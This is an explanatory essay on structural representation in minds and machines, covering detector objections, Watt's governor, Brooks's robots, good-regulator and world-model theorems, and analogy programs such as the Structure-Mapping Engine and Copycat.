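Several philosophers object that simple detectors also meet these conditions. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that detectors are structural representations, and Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro made a similar case in 2020. The states of a thermostat's metal strip have the same order as the temperatures, and the thermostat works partly because of this match. If that is enough for structural representation, then structural representation can't be what separates minds from thermostats.

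Artiga examines the objection with an even simpler example. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound bats hunt with. Suppose one such cell is either on or off and fires 50 times faster when on, and suppose the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. The relation "fires 50 times faster than" between the cell's two states then corresponds to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of" between the two sounds, and the cricket escapes bats because its cell is on at the right times.

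Whether this correspondence is a structural representation depends on what the system has to use. On the first definition that Artiga considers, the correspondence must explain how the system succeeds by using its individual states, and the cricket's cell qualifies. On the second, it must explain how the system succeeds by using both its states and the relations between them, and the cell doesn't qualify. Suppose a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster when on than when off, instead of 50 times, but the cell still turned on only in response to ultrasound. The cricket would escape just as often, so it doesn't use the relation between the two firing rates.

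The second definition is still very permissive, because it covers ordinary associative learning. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the bees there learn to associate pink with nectar. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, the first group can no longer find food reliably, because the link in their brains never matched a lasting link in the world. These bees rely on a relation between two inner states, but the mechanism might be just two connected detectors.

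Artiga then considers three further requirements, each added to the ones before:

| Added requirement | Example that meets it |
|---|---|
| Some part of the system responds to the relation itself | Cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step to mark both as features of one object, if a disputed theory of perception is right |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on its states | An insect finds a feeding place by comparing its current view with a stored one |
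| The system can use the structure without current input | A rat plans a route with its place cells |

Artiga doubts that any version supports the claim that these mechanisms are clear cases of representation because they use a correspondence. The loose versions include detectors, and the strict versions may exclude them only because of the added requirements. A rat planning a route is dealing with places it can't currently sense, which would be a good reason to credit it with representations whether or not a correspondence was involved. A mechanism can also meet some of the requirements without meeting others. An animal's body clock, for instance, keeps time for days without daylight, but it may be only a detector of the time of day.

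This is a strong argument against treating structural representation as a single natural kind. It is less damaging to the claim that correspondence helps determine what a state represents. Planning ahead might explain why the rat has representations at all, but it wouldn't explain why a link between two cells represents two places as close together. The correspondence explains that, if the rat uses it.

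Facchin argued that some detectors satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had replied to Morgan that one could scramble the order of the thermostat strip's lengths without harm, as long as each length still went with the right temperature and response. Facchin answered that one could not scramble the order in which the strip takes on those lengths over time. If the room goes from cool to warm to hot, the strip has to pass through the corresponding states in that order or the thermostat will fail.

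The answer is ingenious, but it doesn't show that the thermostat uses the order. If the order is wrong, the strip is in the wrong state at some moment, and that is enough to explain the failure. Nothing in the thermostat responds to the relation between its present state and an earlier one.

For the other conditions, Facchin describes working robots and an imaginary smoke alarm. Some fires leave heavy fumes near the floor, where a detector on the ceiling can't sense them. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge while the alarm rings and keeps it ringing after the fire is out. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the charge corresponds to the fumes without any contact with them. A second sensor shuts off the alarm as false if it detects no heat within a set time. The device seems to meet all four conditions, even though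 the capacitor only acts as a battery.

Shea's version of the second condition excludes this device as well. Each fire leaves a single amount of charge, which determines how long the alarm rings, and nothing compares one amount with another. Shea says the same of the honeybee's dance. Different dances correspond systematically to different directions, but a bee following one dance doesn't need to compare it with others. The fly's steering system is different because it compares a heading with a goal.

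Facchin has since withdrawn the claim that detectors function as maps. A map has parts whose arrangement matches that of its target, but a single state of a thermostat has no such parts. Only the thermostat's whole range of states matches the range of temperatures. Facchin now distinguishes four kinds of structural representation: maps, computer simulations, ranges of states that match ranges of conditions, and sequences of states that match sequences of events. All detectors belong to the fourth kind, and those with graded states also belong to the third. Mamak and Miłkowski's account allows a system to use several correspondences at once, so one brain could use more than one of these kinds.

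Maley rejects the division and argues that structural representation is analog representation, in which one magnitude stands for another and increases or decreases with it. A thermometer does this in one dimension and a photograph in two. This rules out the arbitrary relations that make correspondences trivial, because the magnitudes must already have an order. But it also puts thermometers and maps in the same category, which Ramsey wanted to avoid. Maley accepts this because he means the theory to classify representations, not to explain what makes something a representation. For example, a statue in his office warms and cools with the air but doesn't represent the temperature.

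Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder defend the original strategy of comparing inner mechanisms with maps. Biologists call the heart a pump because it moves fluid as other pumps do, and likewise a mechanism that works like a map is a representation. Williams quotes their requirement that success depend on how closely the mechanism resembles the relevant things in the world. The cricket's cell fails this requirement if the resemblance is between relations, because changing the ratio of its firing rates makes no difference. Lee and Calder treat the four conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so they can allow that some detectors represent in another way.

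Shea goes further and accepts that many simple systems have representations, even when nobody needs to mention them to explain the behaviour. In the same way, general relativity is true of both Mercury's orbit and a cannonball's path, though physicists need it to explain only the orbit. Shea can therefore say that a cricket's cell represents ultrasound without representing any relation. The cricket remains a problem for Ramsey, who wanted structural representation to distinguish real representations from mere links in a causal chain.

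## Whether competent behaviour requires an inner model

A cricket can escape bats without anything like an inner map, and some philosophers and roboticists think much more impressive behaviour doesn't need one either. Others have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable system must contain a model of its world. Examples like the cricket are good evidence that competent behaviour sometimes doesn't require structural correspondence, and the proofs establish less about the inside of a system than the papers' titles suggest.

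### Watt's steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that minds are more like a steam-engine governor than like a computer. James Watt wanted an engine's flywheel to turn at a constant speed even when the steam pressure and the load changed. He attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two hinged arms from it, with a metal ball on the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing up and out. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

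Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Such a device would pass representations of speed and pressure from one part to another, whereas Watt's governor has no such steps.

It is tempting to reply that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at a steady speed ω, they settle at an angle φ from the vertical for which

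cos φ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 25 cm long settle at about 6° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, 43° at 70 and 56° at 80. The angles have the same order as the speeds, like the heights of a thermometer's column.

Van Gelder objected that correlation is not enough for representation, and that even the correlation fails while the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind. His main argument was that speed and angle continuously determine each other. He relied on an equation that Maxwell published in 1868:

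d²φ/dt² = ω² sin φ cos φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt

where r measures friction. The speed determines how the angle accelerates, not what the angle is, and the angle in turn affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought that "representation" was the wrong concept for so close a coupling.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the valve can't respond to the flywheel's speed directly, and that Watt added the arms to convert the speed into something the valve could use. The angle of the arms therefore stands in for the speed, even if it lags behind and even though it helps to change the speed. This seems right, but it gives little support to the view that cognition needs inner maps. The governor is a detector that controls an engine very well, but nothing in it responds to the relation between one angle and another, so it fails Shea's test for exploiting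 a correspondence.

Whether minds work the same way is a further question. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, but treats it as an open empirical hypothesis. The hypothesis does not rule out representations. Bechtel points out that van Gelder and Robert Port had already accepted that states and trajectories of a dynamical system can represent things.

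### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar case by building machines. Earlier robots typically used their sensors to build a model of the room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. He built his robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors. In one called Allen, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

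Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm moved until its two fingers were on either side of a can, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The can itself triggered the grasp, so no other part of the robot had to signal that a can was there.

Brooks rejected the detailed, objective model that earlier researchers had tried to give their machines, but not every kind of representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey named after Brooks's 1991 paper, quotes his complaint that critics read him as advocating "absolutely no representation".

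Maja Matarić's robot Toto, built in his own laboratory, had to travel to places beyond the range of its sensors, so looking again was not enough. Toto recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors as nodes, and linked the nodes for neighbouring landmarks. When someone gave it a destination, activation spread from that node through the links, and the robot set off in the direction from which the activation reached its present position. If the links had not matched the layout of the building, Toto would have gone the wrong way. It therefore needed this match, which is an exploited correspondence of the kind that Shea proposes for rats.

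### Hutto and Myin on basic minds

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that simple minds have content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they defend a version of enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Their main argument can be put in four steps:

1. A state has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate.
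2. The only natural relation on which scientists could base the content of simple minds is covariation, in which one thing varies reliably with another.
3. Covariation is not content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings are neither true nor false.
4. So simple minds have no content.

Hutto and Myin think content begins with language and other shared practices. Before that, an animal can respond to a particular thing, such as food, because evolution has shaped it to do so.

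Defenders of structural representation can reject the second step, since an exploited correspondence is also a natural relation and can be more or less close. Suppose a rat's place cells wrongly link two places. Hutto and Myin answer that this mismatch is not an inaccurate statement about the maze, whereas Shea counts it as a misrepresentation because it explains the rat's failure. The two sides can agree about everything inside the rat and still disagree about whether any of it is correct or incorrect. So even if Hutto and Myin are right, rats may still rely on an inner structure that matches the maze to find their way.

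### Tasks about things that are absent

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to this line of argument in 1994. They pointed out that the governor and Brooks's robots deal with things that constantly act on them. Other tasks are, in their term, representation-hungry. Some, such as planning next year's holiday, concern things that are absent or merely possible. Others, such as picking out all the valuable objects in a room, require treating things alike when they share no obvious physical feature. A person in London deciding whether to move to Lisbon cannot use Lisbon as its own model, so something inside the person has to stand in for it.

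Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager tested a task of this kind in 2002. They handed people rods of gradually increasing or decreasing length and asked them whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The answers depended on the sequence of rods, as a dynamical model without representations predicted. But the rod was in the person's hand and the object was in view, so only the reaching was imaginary. The model also describes how judgements shift from one trial to the next, but does not explain how people judge a reach in the first place.

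A better counter-reply is that an absent thing can affect behaviour through traces left by earlier encounters with it, and a trace need not be a model. Clark and Toribio's argument makes it hard to deny that planners need inner stand-ins of some sort, but it does not establish whether those stand-ins are more like maps or sentences.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

A proof that capable agents need models could establish any of three things:

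- **Information:** someone could work out the world's structure from the agent's behaviour.
- **Correspondence:** a structure inside the agent matches the world's.
- **Use:** the agent succeeds because its processing depends on that match.

Something can carry information about the world without sharing its structure, as in the example of the road distances read aloud. A structural correspondence may also go unused, as with the neurons whose colours happened to match the order of the towns.

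Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known attempt at such a proof. Their regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together produce an outcome. Suppose that a room reaches the following temperatures, in degrees Celsius:

| Response | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 15 | 20 | 25 |
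| Cool | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as best if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. The best regulator here heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, so the room is always at 20 °C.

The general proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a best regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best after all.
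2. So all the responses that a best regulator gives to the same event lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.
3. If it does this for every event, its response becomes a function of the event.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model of the system. They conclude that to regulate successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

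"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" claims more in its title than it proves. If a room had two equally good heaters, a regulator that tossed a coin between them on cold days would do just as well as one that always used the same heater, but its response would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call these regulators unnecessarily complex. The function can also be constant. A deep cellar might stay at 20 °C in all weather if left alone, so its best regulator does nothing, and this counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy in the temperature isn't even a sign of good control, since a heater that holds a room at exactly 45 °C gets a perfect score on that measure.

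The theorem concerns the regulator's responses rather than its internal states, and a function from events to responses doesn't have to preserve any relations among the events. The theorem therefore doesn't establish correspondence or use. It doesn't even guarantee information, because nobody could learn about the weather from a regulator that always does nothing.

### Robust agents and causal models

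Later theorems reach stronger conclusions by assuming that an agent succeeds in many situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to that environment.

Suppose a harbour master closes the port whenever the barometer falls. This works until someone tampers with the barometer. Then a harbour master who knows only that low readings and storms go together will close the port on calm days. If a harbour master decides well however people interfere with the barometer, the air pressure or the ships, those decisions must reflect what causes what. The theorem shows that such an agent's decisions across many altered environments reveal causes as well as correlations, whatever the agent's internal workings.

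### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) changed the goal instead of the environment. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action taken in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and follows a fixed rule that picks an action based on its history and goal. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

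The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, someone who has only the agent's rule can then calculate an estimate P̂ for which

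|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a result with a probability of 0.3, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, and at most about 0.02 if n = 1,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the limit with n = 1,001 is about 0.06. The limit is weak for rare events. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error could be nearly five times the probability itself.

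We can recover the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 30 per cent of the time, and that the agent can always return to the closed door and try again. We ask the agent to push ten times and to choose between two bets, one that the door will open at most r times and the other that it will open more than r times. Each bet begins with a different move, so the agent's first move reveals its choice.

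If r is 2, the better option is "more than 2", which has a 62 per cent chance of success. If r is 3, it is "at most 3", which has a 65 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches options as r goes from 2 to 3, so we can infer that the door opens between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields the whole model.

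Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the model-recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The method does not work on short-sighted agents, which choose each action only for its immediate result. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, such an agent will push, whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 90. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices place no limits on the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to Watt's governor, because the governor has only one goal.

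Handling new goals requires less knowledge than handling new environments. If two features of the world always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only if someone interferes with one of them.

### What the theorem leaves open inside the agent

Other researchers have taken the 2025 theorem to show that general agents need world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate software agents' environments, cites it for this claim. But people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent contains anything like a simulator.

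The theorem shows only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains information about the world. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. If an agent were just an enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal, we could recover the door's probability from its choices, but no part of the agent would have to be arranged like the world, and it would never calculate anything from the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random, but a table could also meet those conditions.

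Real agents can't be tables of this kind. An environment with 20 states has about 10⁶⁵ possible goals that are sequences of 50 states, while the world model consists of only 2,000 probabilities. An agent that does well across all those goals almost certainly works out its actions from something much more compact, and an inner structure that matches the environment is a natural candidate. This is a good reason to look for such a structure, but it rests on the limits of memory, not on the theorem. It also applies only to broad competence. A network trained on taxi journeys can give good directions even though the street map implied by its answers is incoherent.

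### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. To count as good, a regulator only has to be able to keep things within acceptable limits indefinitely. It does not have to be the simplest or the best, or to see everything in its environment.

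A thermostat shows how the interpretation works. Suppose a room warms one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 25 °C and on at 19 °C. If the room starts in this range, it will be from 19 to 24 °C whenever the heating is on, and from 20 to 25 °C whenever it is off. An observer can treat each range as what the thermostat believes about the room's temperature in that state.

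The beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who thought the room was between 19 and 24 °C and knew the heating was on would expect it to be between 20 and 25 °C a minute later. If the sensor then registered 25, they would conclude that the room was at exactly 25 °C, which is within the range for "off", the state the thermostat enters. If it didn't, they would conclude that the room was between 20 and 24 °C, which is within the range for "on". The thermostat's states therefore change as the beliefs of a forgetful but consistent reasoner would.

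Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator in general terms, using a set of combined states of the agent and its environment. Every state in the set must be acceptable, and the pair must never leave the set once it is inside. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs of this kind that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

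Because the theorem is so general, some of the models it covers are trivial. It applies to a detective who eliminates suspects, whose beliefs depend on each clue, but also to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single belief about the door that never changes. Virgo and colleagues don't think the doorstop's beliefs are worth taking seriously. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, because the observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set of states to use. However, only some patterns of behaviour allow such an interpretation, so the choice is not arbitrary.

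When the interpretation is not trivial, this theorem comes closer to correspondence than the others do, because changes inside the agent match changes outside it. But the doorstop shows that the theorem can't guarantee a nontrivial correspondence. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the correspondence, since the thermostat satisfies the theorem without comparing one of its states with the other. Showing use requires an intervention, like Green and colleagues' rotation of the activity in the fly's brain.

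## The difference between matching structures and recognising an analogy

In the cases so far, somebody chose the elements and relations before looking for a match. A neuroscientist who compares place cells with a maze already knows which cells to record and which distances to measure. Someone who realises that heat moves along a metal bar much as water moves through a pipe has to decide for themselves what to describe, which relations matter and which differences to ignore. A matching procedure takes two finished descriptions and finds the pairing of their parts that preserves the most relations, so it makes none of these decisions. A homomorphism can also leave out detail, but only after someone has chosen which relations it must preserve.

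### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar is uninformative until we say in what respect. In one of his examples, an onlooker at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

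We can't avoid the choice by counting all the properties that two things share. Suppose that any set of things counts as a property, much as any set of pairs counted as a relation in Newman's theorem. A and B, two of the four towns on the road, are then both in four sets: the set of just those two, the set that adds C, the set that adds D, and the set of all four. Every other pair, including A and D, also shares four sets. With n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count no two are more alike than any others.

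People may follow regular patterns in choosing the respects in which they compare things, so Goodman's argument doesn't show that judgements of similarity are arbitrary. A theory of analogy has to describe those patterns.

### Gentner's preference for connected relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in 1983. According to the theory, people interpreting an analogy largely disregard what each thing is like on its own and look for a system of relations that holds in both a familiar situation and a new one.

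*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) turns the theory into rules. Each item in one situation pairs with at most one item in the other. If two relations pair up, the things they relate must pair up too, in corresponding positions. The rules exclude properties of single things, such as being liquid, unless they belong to a larger pattern of relations.

These rules still allow many mappings, and Gentner's systematicity principle ranks them. It favours relations that are linked by other relations over isolated ones. The depth of these links is measured by order. An object has order 0, and an expression has an order one higher than the highest-order item in it. A beaker has order 0, the pressure in the beaker order 1, "the pressure in the beaker is greater than the pressure in the vial" order 2, and "this difference causes water to flow" order 3. A mapping that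 includes the causal statement also includes the lower-order expressions within it, so it explains something as well as listing shared facts.

The comparison "Kool-Aid is like juice" relies on shared properties as well as shared relations, and "the road is like a silver ribbon" relies mostly on appearance. In experiments that Falkenhainer and colleagues cite, adults judged analogies sounder when the two situations shared a connected system of relations. Eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, did better at difficult mappings when the familiar situation had such a system.

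### Water flow and heat flow, step by step

The Structure-Mapping Engine is a program that applies these rules. In its standard example, a pipe joins a beaker of water to a vial. The beaker is described as having greater pressure and a greater diameter than the vial, and the difference in pressure causes water to flow through the pipe from the beaker to the vial. The description also includes the facts that water is liquid and has a flat top.

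In the second situation, a bar joins hot coffee to an ice cube. The coffee has the higher temperature, and heat flows through the bar from the coffee to the ice cube. The coffee is liquid and has a flat top. The description does not include what causes the heat to flow.

1. **Local matches.** The program pairs statements that use the same relation or property. "Flows" pairs with "flows", "liquid" with "liquid" and "flat top" with "flat top". "Greater than" for temperature pairs with "greater than" for pressure and also with "greater than" for diameter. The program then pairs the things that these statements are about. Relations must be identical, but measured quantities may differ, so temperature can pair with pressure. The descriptions contain 14 and 10 items, which would allow 140 pairs, but the program proposes only 14.
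2. **Consistency checks.** The program records which pairs exclude each other. The flow statements pair water with heat, while the liquid statements pair water with coffee, so these two matches can't belong to the same mapping. Nor can the coffee's temperature pair with both the beaker's pressure and its diameter.
3. **Merging.** Each matched statement, together with everything beneath it, forms a fragment, which gives five fragments. The program joins the pressure and flow fragments, because "causes" connects them in the description of the water. It also joins the liquid and flat-top fragments, which both pair water with coffee. The diameter fragment remains separate.
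4. **Candidate inferences.** "Causes" has no partner in the description of the coffee, but the two statements it connects do. The program therefore copies it across and proposes that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.
5. **Scoring.** Every pair receives a score and passes 80 per cent of it to the pairs beneath it, so things involved in more of the matched structure score higher. The beaker and the coffee score about 0.93, while the pipe and the bar, which appear only in the flow statements, score about 0.63. A mapping's score is the sum of the scores of its pairs.

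| Mapping | Objects paired | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and flow | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 |
| Diameter | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 |
| Liquid and flat top | Water–coffee | 2.44 |

The first mapping scores highest and is the only one that produces an inference. The inference happens to be true, but the program has no knowledge of physics to check it against. The score measures how much connected structure the descriptions share, and Falkenhainer and colleagues leave the tests of truth and usefulness to other programs.

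### Why exact matching becomes expensive

Most of these steps stay manageable as descriptions grow, but combining the fragments may not. Suppose each description lists N objects, all of them red. Any object in one list can pair with any object in the other, and nothing favours one complete pairing over another, so the program has to construct all of them. As in unsupervised alignment, the number of complete pairings grows very quickly, reaching about 1.3 trillion for fifteen objects.

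Relations reduce the number of possible pairings. If the first object pushes the second, the second heats the third and the third melts the fourth, pairing one of these statements with its counterpart determines the matches for two objects at once. The program therefore works quickly on a well-connected explanation and slowly on many unconnected facts that repeat the same few terms.

By 1998 the engine was using a faster, "greedy" method of merging, as Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) explain in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. This method adds the most promising fragment that fits and doesn't go back to try alternatives, so it can miss the best mapping. Its speed makes longer descriptions practical, but somebody still has to decide what goes into them, because a full description of a kitchen with a cup of coffee in it would include even the colour of the cup and the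 time on the clock.

### Copycat's letter puzzles

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell built a program, Copycat, to study how people make that decision. It solves puzzles about short strings of letters, such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?"

In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and people are asked to change ijk in the same way. *The Copycat Project*, by Hofstadter and Mitchell, reports that almost everyone answers ijl. They describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", meaning the next letter of the alphabet. "Replace the rightmost letter by d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd. "Replace every c by d" also fits, and leaves ijk unchanged.

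People also adjust a rule to suit the new string. If aabc becomes aabd, the literal answer for ijkk is ijkl, but many people treat the two k's as a unit and answer ijll. Others notice that the double letter is on the left of aabc and on the right of ijkk, so they read the second string backwards, replace its leftmost letter with the one before it in the alphabet, and answer hjkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this substitution of one concept for another slippage. "Letter" slips to "group of letters" in the first answer, and "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor" in the second. They think that concepts slip only when something in the puzzle prompts it. Nothing in ijk suggests reading it backwards, so hjk would be a bizarre answer to the original puzzle.

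In one Copycat problem, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change xyz in the same way. Replacing the rightmost letter by its successor fails because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again after z. Hofstadter and Mitchell admire the answer wyz. The string abc starts at the first letter of the alphabet and goes forwards from left to right, while xyz starts at the last letter and goes backwards from right to left. So a corresponds to z and c to x, and the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor".

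Despite all this slippage, wyz is an exact match. Reversing the alphabet pairs a with z, b with y, c with x and d with w, and turns every successor into a predecessor. If we also swap left and right, abc becomes xyz and abd becomes wyz. The answer ijl is exact for a simpler reason, because moving every letter eight places along turns abc into ijk and abd into ijl. This doesn't work for xyz, because the shift that turns abc into xyz would move the d in abd past z. Checking the reversal is easy, so the difficulty is in thinking of it.

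### How one concept slips into another

Copycat has a network of about 60 concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one slips into the other. The kind of link is also a concept in the network. "Opposite" labels the links between "left" and "right" and between "successor" and "predecessor", so when "opposite" becomes active, all these links shorten. This is why one reversal makes others more likely.

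The designers also gave each concept a fixed depth, meant to reflect how far it is from what anyone can see directly. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter "a". Deep concepts stay active longer and usually resist slipping, on the theory that good analogies preserve what is deep and let superficial features change.

Small pieces of code called codelets build an interpretation of the strings. One might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, another might estimate whether a link between them is worth making, and a third might make it. The program picks the next codelet at random, but more urgent ones are more likely to be picked. Many possible interpretations therefore develop at once, at different speeds, and incompatible ones compete. For example, abc can be a group that runs forwards through the alphabet from left to right, or one that runs backwards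 from right to left, but not both at once.

A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It is high when the program has built little structure and low when it has built a lot that fits together. If one letter is twice as prominent as another, a codelet is twice as likely to examine it at a medium temperature. At a high temperature, the codelet is almost equally likely to examine either letter, and at a low temperature it nearly always examines the more prominent one.

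In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter follow one run of their program on the xyz puzzle. The temperature starts at 100. The program pairs c with z because both are rightmost, and the temperature falls to 76 and then to 71. It groups each string as a sequence going forwards to the right, and the temperature drops almost to zero. The program then tries to replace z with its successor and fails.

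The failure raises the temperature back to 100, so existing structures break more easily. It also makes the concept "z" highly active, and the activity spreads to "last letter of the alphabet" and from there to "first letter". The program can now pair a with z, which it had no reason to do before. It starts reading xyz from right to left, the temperature falls to 60 and then much lower, and the program produces the answer wyz.

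This run was unusually good. On most runs, the program never paired a with z or soon broke the pair. Its more common answers were xyd, yyz and an unchanged xyz.

The final temperature also gives a rough rating of an answer. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, ran the program about 650 times on the puzzle in which abc becomes abd and mrrjjj has to change in the same way. Its most common answer was mrrkkk, with an average final temperature of 42. The answer mrrjjjj had the lowest average, 14. It depends on noticing that the groups in mrrjjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and changing them to 1, 2 and 4. The rating shows how coherent the program's interpretation is, but it depends on depths the designers assigned, so it isn't independent evidence that an answer is good.

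### The 1992 critique of hand-made descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that people do the difficult part for programs like the Structure-Mapping Engine, which start from small descriptions that "have the relevant information selected and ready for immediate use". They made the same objection to BACON, a program that found scientific laws in tables of data that people had prepared.

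In the water example, the second description already has something called heat flowing from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar. Whoever wrote that had already thought of warming as a kind of flow, which is most of the analogy. The program found the best way to line up the two descriptions and added one missing cause.

Small differences in wording also affect whether the engine finds a match, as an example from its own defenders shows. It can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee", because "louder than" and "bigger than" are different relations. If the same facts are reworded as "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's" and "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's", the engine can match them, because both now use the relation "greater than".

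Chalmers and colleagues went further, concluding from the dependence on descriptions that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking "even in principle". In their view, adding a separate module to supply the descriptions would therefore not fix a matching program. They offered Copycat as the alternative because it builds its descriptions while it compares the strings.

### The 1998 reply

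Forbus and colleagues accept that the result of a comparison depends on the descriptions, but they don't accept that describing and comparing are inseparable. Breathing and blood circulation also depend on each other, yet physiologists learn a great deal by studying them separately. Even for Copycat, Mitchell's own 1993 account distinguishes the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them.

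Their main example is PHINEAS, a program that Brian Falkenhainer built around the engine. PHINEAS received a description of how the temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. Its theories could not explain the changes, so it searched its stored cases for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. It used the engine to pair pressure with temperature and proposed a new process that amounts to heat flow.

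PHINEAS then had to work out what corresponds to the liquid's path. It had stored the facts that such a path is a kind of connection and that an object in a liquid is in contact with the liquid, so it could treat the contact between the brick and the water as the path. Finally, it simulated the new process to check whether the process would produce the observed temperatures. A separate matcher can therefore help to build and revise descriptions if a program alternates between matching and checking.

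An experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues suggests that people do something similar. They showed people an ambiguous figure next to one with three prongs or one with four, and asked what the two had in common. People said that both had three prongs in the first case and four in the second. Comparison can evidently change a description, as Chalmers and colleagues said, but Forbus and colleagues can also explain the result. In their account, people first see some bumps, the comparison suggests how many to count as prongs, and they look again. They add that nobody could see six prongs, so the figure limits how far a description can change.

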